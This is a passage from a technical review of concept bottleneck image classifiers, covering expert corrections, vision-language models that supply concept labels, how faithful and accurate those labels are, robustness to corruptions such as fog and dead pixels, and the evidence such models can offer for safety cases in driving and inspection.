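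Imperfect corrections helped most when the simulated person checked only one concept. Further checks reduced accuracy, probably because the person was less reliable than the detectors on the remaining concepts. Average reliability can also mislead. A language model correcting concepts was right about 80% of the time, like the simulated person, but its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Across the two lists, the person's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. A clinic should therefore measure how reliable its experts are on the concepts that its detectors often get wrong. In the prostate study, some of the patterns on which pathologists disagreed were also rare, so detectors would have few examples to learn from.

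The benchmark also shows that a plausible expert rule can do harm. The researchers prevented the class head from counting knees as evidence against a robot type, although the true rule did so. This restriction lowered accuracy during training only from 93.0% to 91.5%. Before corrections, the restricted model was even more accurate than the unrestricted one on test images, because its knee detector was no better than guessing. But correcting all concepts raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unrestricted model. A team that writes its own mapping should therefore test it with true concept values as well as with the detectors' outputs.

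The number of concepts matters most when all of them must be right, as in the benchmark's Sudoku task. If each detector is independently wrong 1% of the time, the model would reject 11% of valid boards when there are 12 conditions and 38% when there are 48.

Image quality had a similar effect. The model had to be right on 99% of the boards it answered. It could answer 79.8% of the boards without help when each cell was 50 pixels wide, and 58.8% at 10 pixels. At the smaller size, each detector was only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. An ordinary network answered less than 5% of the boards at either size. The researchers expect similar results in other tasks where many conditions must all be met, such as checking documents, but warn that performance on real data may be lower.

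### Defects on moulded parts

Product inspection often works like the Sudoku task, because a part passes only if it has no unacceptable defect. *Subtasks enable solving complex inspection problems*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, proposes concept modules for inspecting injection-moulded plastic parts, such as syringes and electronic housings. It lists defects such as excess plastic along an edge, gaps where the mould did not fill, sunken surfaces, and marks left when the machine ejects the part.

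The mapping is easier to write for product defects than for pedestrians, because the manufacturer decides which defects a product may have. Two products can share detectors but have different rules. For example, a shallow dent might be acceptable inside a housing but not on a syringe. The concepts are the difficult part, because dents vary in depth and the permitted depth depends on the product. Fraunhofer IKS also suggests using the detected defects to adjust production, for example by reducing the injection speed when excess plastic appears.

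The institute describes these advantages but reports no error rates and no comparison with an ordinary network. Fraunhofer IKS's *Modular Concept Learning* also lists white blood cell analysis as a use, with concepts such as cell size and nucleus shape, but gives no results for it. A manufacturer could test whether modules are reusable by training a defect detector on one product and running it unchanged on another. The manufacturer should also measure how many good parts the complete system rejects, because a false alarm from any one detector fails the part.

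## Letting vision-language models supply the concepts

Hand labels limit how large a concept-based classifier can become. ImageNet, a standard collection, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and people would need to supply over five billion labels to check every training photograph for about 4,600 concepts. Since 2023, researchers have instead taken concept values from vision-language models, which are networks trained on images with text. This removes most of the labelling work, but it also means nobody has checked whether a score named "yellow belly" is high for birds with yellow bellies.

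### From class names to concept scores

Most of these methods use CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image and a phrase that fit together get embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions are, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. CLIP can therefore score any photograph for "red border" without a labelled example.

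Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, use these scores to build a concept layer in four steps:

1. **Find names.** They ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and broader categories that include it. A program then deletes names that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or another concept, or a poor match for all the training images.
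2. **Compute target scores.** CLIP compares every remaining name with every training image.
3. **Train the concept layer.** An image network, which need not be CLIP, stays frozen. For each concept, a new layer computes a weighted sum of the network's outputs, and training adjusts the weights until the sum rises and falls with CLIP's score. Both sets of scores are standardised and cubed for this comparison, which turns a value of 3 into 27 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the strongest matches count most. The researchers drop any concept whose similarity to CLIP's scores stays below 0.45 on held-out images.
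4. **Fit the class head.** The head is linear, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero and leaves 25 to 35 concepts per class.

Asking GPT-3 for things found around an object is risky in a safety-critical use. For a roadwork sign, it could return "orange barriers", and that shortcut would become an official concept. For birds, Oikarinen and colleagues asked only for features.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced post-hoc concept bottleneck models in 2023. The concept layer needs no training if the frozen network is CLIP's image encoder. Each concept is a direction *c* in the embedding space, given by the CLIP embedding of the concept's name. An image with embedding *z* gets the score (*z* · *c*) / ‖*c*‖², where ‖*c*‖ is the length of *c*. If labelled examples of the concept are available, *c* can instead be a concept activation vector, as in TCAV. A sparse linear head then computes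 the class from these scores.

DCBM, a method from 2025, uses image crops instead of names. The segmentation model SAM 2 cuts regions out of a few dozen training images per class, CLIP computes an embedding for each crop, and an algorithm groups similar crops. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) use one typical crop from each group as the concept. Its embedding replaces *c* in the formula above. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The model then subtracts each number's average and divides by its standard deviation, and a linear head computes the class from the results. A penalty again keeps the head's weights small.

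DCBM's concepts have no names, so a person has to look at each crop and decide what it shows. If a crop shows a whole bird, the concept is closer to a class than to a feature an engineer could write a requirement for.

### Scale and accuracy

Oikarinen and colleagues built an ImageNet model with 4,505 concepts, which was, to their knowledge, the first concept bottleneck model of that size. Training on one graphics processor took between a few minutes and 20 hours, depending on the image collection. The ImageNet model classified 72.0% of photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary network. On CUB, the figures were 74.3% and 76.7%.

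Zhang and colleagues rebuilt all three kinds of model on the same CLIP image encoder, which makes their figures easier to compare.

| | ImageNet concepts | ImageNet accuracy | CUB concepts | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 2,048 | 69.8% | 1,024 | 75.8% |
| Label-free | 4,589 | 75.5% | 329 | 75.1% |
| Post-hoc | 4,589 | 72.0% | 112 | 77.7% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP embeddings, no concepts | – | 79.7% | – | 81.4% |
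| CLIP choosing the best-fitting class name, no training | – | 68.3% | – | 55.4% |

The concept layers reduced accuracy by between 4 and 10 percentage points on ImageNet and between 4 and 6 on CUB. The most accurate concept model on CUB still relied on human annotations, which Zhang and colleagues used to train its 112 post-hoc directions.

Stronger image networks raise these figures. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, report 81.6% on ImageNet and 86.7% on CUB. They list 84.0% and 81.0% for LaBo, a 2023 model that also uses CLIP scores. The models have different image networks, so the figures don't show which concept method is best. The paper also doesn't make clear which network produced its CUB result, since the main text names a ResNet-18 and the appendix names a much stronger encoder.

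### Accurate classes from meaningless concepts

Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept names with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and then with words from an article on Roman law. With either list, a linear model still classified more than 85% of photographs correctly on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

Suppose an image embedding has only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the best score for a class is 3*a* + *b*. A concept layer computes *a* + *b*, named "yellow belly", and *a* − *b*, named "long tail". The head can recover the best score as 2 × (*a* + *b*) + (*a* − *b*) = 3*a* + *b*. Any two different directions would have worked, whatever their names. Whenever the concept layer and the head are both linear, together they are a single linear classifier on the embedding.

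This works best when there are at least as many concepts as numbers in the embedding. The CLIP embeddings in Zhang and colleagues' study have 512 numbers, so thousands of ImageNet concepts can pass on all the information in them. The 112 post-hoc concepts for CUB are too few to do so, but they may still pass on enough to identify most birds. In Park's test, the label-free model that kept its accuracy with shuffled concept labels had 892 concepts.

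*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves that a head can reconstruct the embedding exactly from random directions if the embeddings lie in a flat subspace with no more dimensions than there are directions. In the paper's experiments on everyday photographs, models with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

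Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linear step to the concept layer, so that it no longer merges with the head into one linear classifier. This makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts. Using random strings as concepts then reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, but the model was still right about 60% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. The similarity between a photograph and a random string still depends on the photograph, so it can help to identify the class.

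The non-linear step also lowered accuracy with sensible concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%. Training the head to imitate a classifier without concepts raised it to 85.6%. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that these improved models still need testing for leakage.

They also propose a way to check a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them to probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out. With a vision-language model called SAIL, the entropy on ImageNet100 was 3.66 for sensible concepts and 4.50 for Roman-law words, out of a maximum of about 4.61. But with CLIP, the Roman-law words had slightly lower entropy on CUB than the real bird attributes (4.42 compared with 4.46), so a team that uses CLIP can't rely on this measure to reject an irrelevant list.

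### Comparing machine labels with human ones

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested the machine's concept values directly by comparing them with values that people had checked. They used three image sets: generated 3D shapes, celebrity portraits and the birds in CUB. They gave all models the same concept names, taken from the human annotations, so a poor list of names couldn't explain the differences.

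Besides CLIP, they tested Grounding DINO, which looks for objects described in a phrase, and a small version of LLaVA, which answers questions about images. The table shows average precision and recall, measured against the human labels.

| | Generated shapes | Portraits | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
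| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

Label quality depended heavily on the images. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models labelled the generated shapes poorly because these were too unlike the photographs used in training, since colours and simple shapes should otherwise be easy. A good result on birds is therefore no evidence that the same labeller will work on traffic signs at night. LLaVA's prompt also included the class name, so the model could have produced some correct bird labels from training text about the species rather than from the photograph.

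The researchers then trained concept models on the machine labels and compared them with a standard concept bottleneck model trained on human labels. On birds, the label-free model classified about as well as the standard model, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.68 against 0.69. But it was much worse at giving higher concept scores to images that show the concept, scoring 0.25 against 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model trained on Grounding DINO's labels had far better concepts, at 0.79, but a lower class score of 0.60, so choosing between it and the label-free model by class performance would have meant choosing the worse concepts.

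The concept scores are suitable only for comparing models. Random scores should give 0.5 on this scale, and a value of 0.25 would mean the model tends to rank images in the wrong order. Larger vision-language models may produce better labels, but Debole and colleagues tested none because of the computing power required, so their figures don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

Their experiments used sensible concept names, but automatically generated lists often contain worse ones. In the journal version of the study, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) list concepts that earlier models used to recognise birds in photographs, including "a loud, melodious song", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". A reviewer can delete such names in minutes, but finding a sensible name attached to the wrong image feature takes much longer.

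### Random and systematic labelling errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues found a way to expose such wrong attachments. They used generated images of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which the concepts and the rule linking them to the 36 classes are known. After training each concept layer, they tested it with two heads, one trained on the layer's outputs as usual and one that applied the correct rule.

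| Concept labels used for training | Accuracy, trained head | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 100% | 98% |
| From DINOv3, another pretrained network | 100% | 78% |
| From CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| From Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |
| True labels, but on abstract patterns instead of the target images | 100% | 21% |

The trained heads hid the errors almost completely. If the output named "striped" responds to circles, a trained head can learn to use it as a sign of circles, while the correct rule still treats it as a sign of stripes. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule did little better than the 2.8% accuracy expected from guessing.

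Random errors did far less damage than systematic ones. Suppose a labeller makes 40 mistakes about boats in photographs with water. If it misses 20 boats and reports 20 that aren't there, the mistakes roughly cancel out in training, but if all 40 are false reports, the detector learns to associate water with boats. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' analysis, labelling errors distort training to the extent that the average of (machine label − true label) × (image feature) differs from zero.

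They suggest comparing labellers by the correlation between their labelling errors and image features. Grounding DINO ranked best of the three because it had the lowest correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but its labels produced by far the worst result with the correct rule. The measure doesn't account for the number of errors, so a team also needs the error rate. Calculating either one requires some true labels.

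Another of their checks needs no concept labels from the target images. A team that trains its concept layer on other pictures can train a simple classifier to tell those pictures from the target images. If this classifier has an error rate of *ε*, the difference between the two sets is 2(1 − 2*ε*), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1.8 if it is wrong 5% of the time. Across the four sets of pictures they compared, this value correlated at more than 0.9 with the additional concept errors. A large difference is a good reason to reject a set of training pictures, but a small one doesn't show that the labels are right.

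### What noise, fog and dead pixels do to the concepts

All of these tests used clean images, but fog, noise and dirt can degrade the images from a car's camera. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the three models from the accuracy table on ten types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Four came from a standard benchmark: motion blur, Gaussian noise (random changes in brightness), JPEG compression and fog. The other six imitate sensor and transmission faults: random dead pixels, a regular grid of dead pixels, missing rows or columns, black and white specks, small scattered obstructions and one large covered patch.

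The researchers trained every part of each model on clean images and then left it unchanged. They ran each test image through the model twice, once clean and once corrupted, and compared the embeddings, concept scores and classes. The table shows averages over the ten corruption types at the highest severity. Rank correlation is 1 if all concepts keep their order and 0 if the new order is unrelated to the old one.

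| | Top concept changed | Rank correlation of concepts | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 91% | 0.41 | 70% | 27% |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 83% | 0.48 | 75% | 35% |
| Post-hoc, ImageNet | 82% | 0.48 | 72% | 32% |
| DCBM, CUB | 100% | 0.20 | 76% | 16% |
| Label-free, CUB | 94% | 0.44 | 75% | 23% |
| Post-hoc, CUB | 89% | 0.49 | 78% | 29% |

Gaussian noise reduced accuracy the most, by up to 66 points on ImageNet and 73 on CUB. On ImageNet, covering one large patch reduced accuracy the least, and the models were still right about half the time. On CUB, fog reduced accuracy the least for DCBM, and the regular grid of dead pixels did so for the other two models.

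The embeddings seemed to change much less than the concepts. On ImageNet, even the worst type of corruption left an average cosine similarity of 0.59 between clean and corrupted embeddings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the damage appears mainly in the concept layer. This is true of the explanation, since someone reading the top concepts would usually see a different list.

It is less clearly true of the accuracy. A cosine similarity of 0.59 still means an angle of about 54 degrees. At the middle severity, the linear classifier without concepts lost 23 points on ImageNet, about as many as the three concept models (22 to 25), so most of that loss must come from the embedding. On CUB, the classifier without concepts lost 22 points and the concept models lost 27 to 41, so the concept layers increased the loss there.

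A change in the concepts doesn't always change the predicted class. In one example, motion blur reordered the concepts for a photograph of a cockatoo, but the model still classified the bird correctly. With random dead pixels, the model predicted "American egret".

### Why a monitor can miss the damage

For DCBM, monitoring the overall size or entropy of the concept scores would not have caught such failures. DCBM's softmax makes the scores add up to 1 whether the image is clean or ruined. The 2,048 scores are also nearly equal, at about 0.0005 each, so their entropy is always close to its maximum. At the worst severity, the entropy changed by less than 0.001 and another measure of overall size by less than 0.1%.

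The class head, however, receives these numbers after standardisation, which magnifies small differences. In the cockatoo example with dead pixels, the top concept's value fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The usual spread of this concept is only 0.00003, so its standardised value fell from 4.4 to 1.6. Many such changes reordered the concepts and changed the predicted class, while the total stayed the same.

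A monitor should therefore use the standardised values, and Zhang and colleagues recommend looking at the order of the concepts. They measured changes in this order by comparing each corrupted image with a clean copy, which a car doesn't have. A car could compare successive camera frames instead, but a steady fault such as a dirty lens would affect all of them. Zhang and colleagues leave testing such monitors in real use to future work.

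### Keeping only the stable concepts

Some concept scores changed much more than others. Zhang and colleagues used training images to measure the average change in each concept's score across all corruption types and severities. They then removed the least stable concepts and retrained the head on clean images. The next table shows accuracy at the middle severity, averaged over the ten corruption types.

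| | Concepts kept | Accuracy with all concepts | Gain with stable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 1,200 of 2,048 | 45.1% | 1.3 points |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | 53.2% | 1.1 points |
| Post-hoc, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | 49.7% | 0.7 points |
| DCBM, CUB | 256 of 1,024 | 35.1% | 9.5 points |
| Label-free, CUB | 206 of 329 | 39.7% | 3.2 points |
| Post-hoc, CUB | 84 of 112 | 50.8% | 1.8 points |

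Accuracy on clean images fell by at most half a point, except for the post-hoc model on CUB, which lost 1.6 points. Random selections of the same size never beat the full list on corrupted images, so the gains came from the choice of concepts and not from having fewer of them. The method also helped with a type of corruption that the researchers left out when ranking the concepts. But the linear classifier without concepts remained more accurate, at 56.7% on ImageNet and 59.1% on CUB.

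Selecting concepts by stability can conflict with safety, because stability doesn't measure what a concept is for. DCBM's most stable concepts were large, sharp crops of whole objects, and its least stable ones were small, thin crops with few pixels. The construction symbol on a distant roadwork sign is also a small detail. If its concept is unstable, deleting it would raise the average stability but remove the feature that distinguishes the sign. The team instead needs a better detector or a sensor that works in those conditions.

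### What such a layer can support in a safety case

None of these researchers built a safety case, but their results show which claims would need other evidence.

| Claim | What the machine-supplied layer contributes | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| The concept list suits the task | Many candidate names within hours | Which names are visible features of the object, and which are missing |
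| Each output matches its name | Agreement with a vision-language model, which may be wrong | Concept values on test images, and tests that remove or replace the concept |
| The class depends on what the concepts mean | Almost nothing, if a linear head receives hundreds of continuous scores | Accuracy when an expert's rule replaces the trained head |
| The concepts stay reliable in bad conditions | A quick comparison of clean and corrupted images | Concept values on real images from the vehicle's own camera |

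In a label-free model, the image also affects the class only through the concept outputs. But if those outputs keep all the information in the embedding, this restriction does little to show that the model is safe, and the engineer would have to argue for its safety just as for an ordinary network.

Replacing the trained head with an expert's rule is the most useful of these checks. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiment, this reduced one model's accuracy from 100% to 4%. For traffic signs, a vision-language model adds little because the hand-written table already supplies both the rule and the training labels.

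A vision-language model could save more work for pedestrians or product defects, where no table exists. A team could train detectors on the model's labels and spend its budget for human labelling on test images for the concepts that separate dangerous pairs of classes. Labelling the roughly 3,000 images per concept needed to support a miss rate below one in 1,000 is still much less work than labelling a million training images. The people labelling the test images shouldn't see the model's labels first, because they may repeat its mistakes.

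Vision-language models can also help find test images. An engineer who suspects that a roadwork detector relies on orange barriers could use one to search a large image collection for barriers without signs and signs without barriers, then check the results by hand. A wrong search result takes a few seconds to check and never reaches the classifier.
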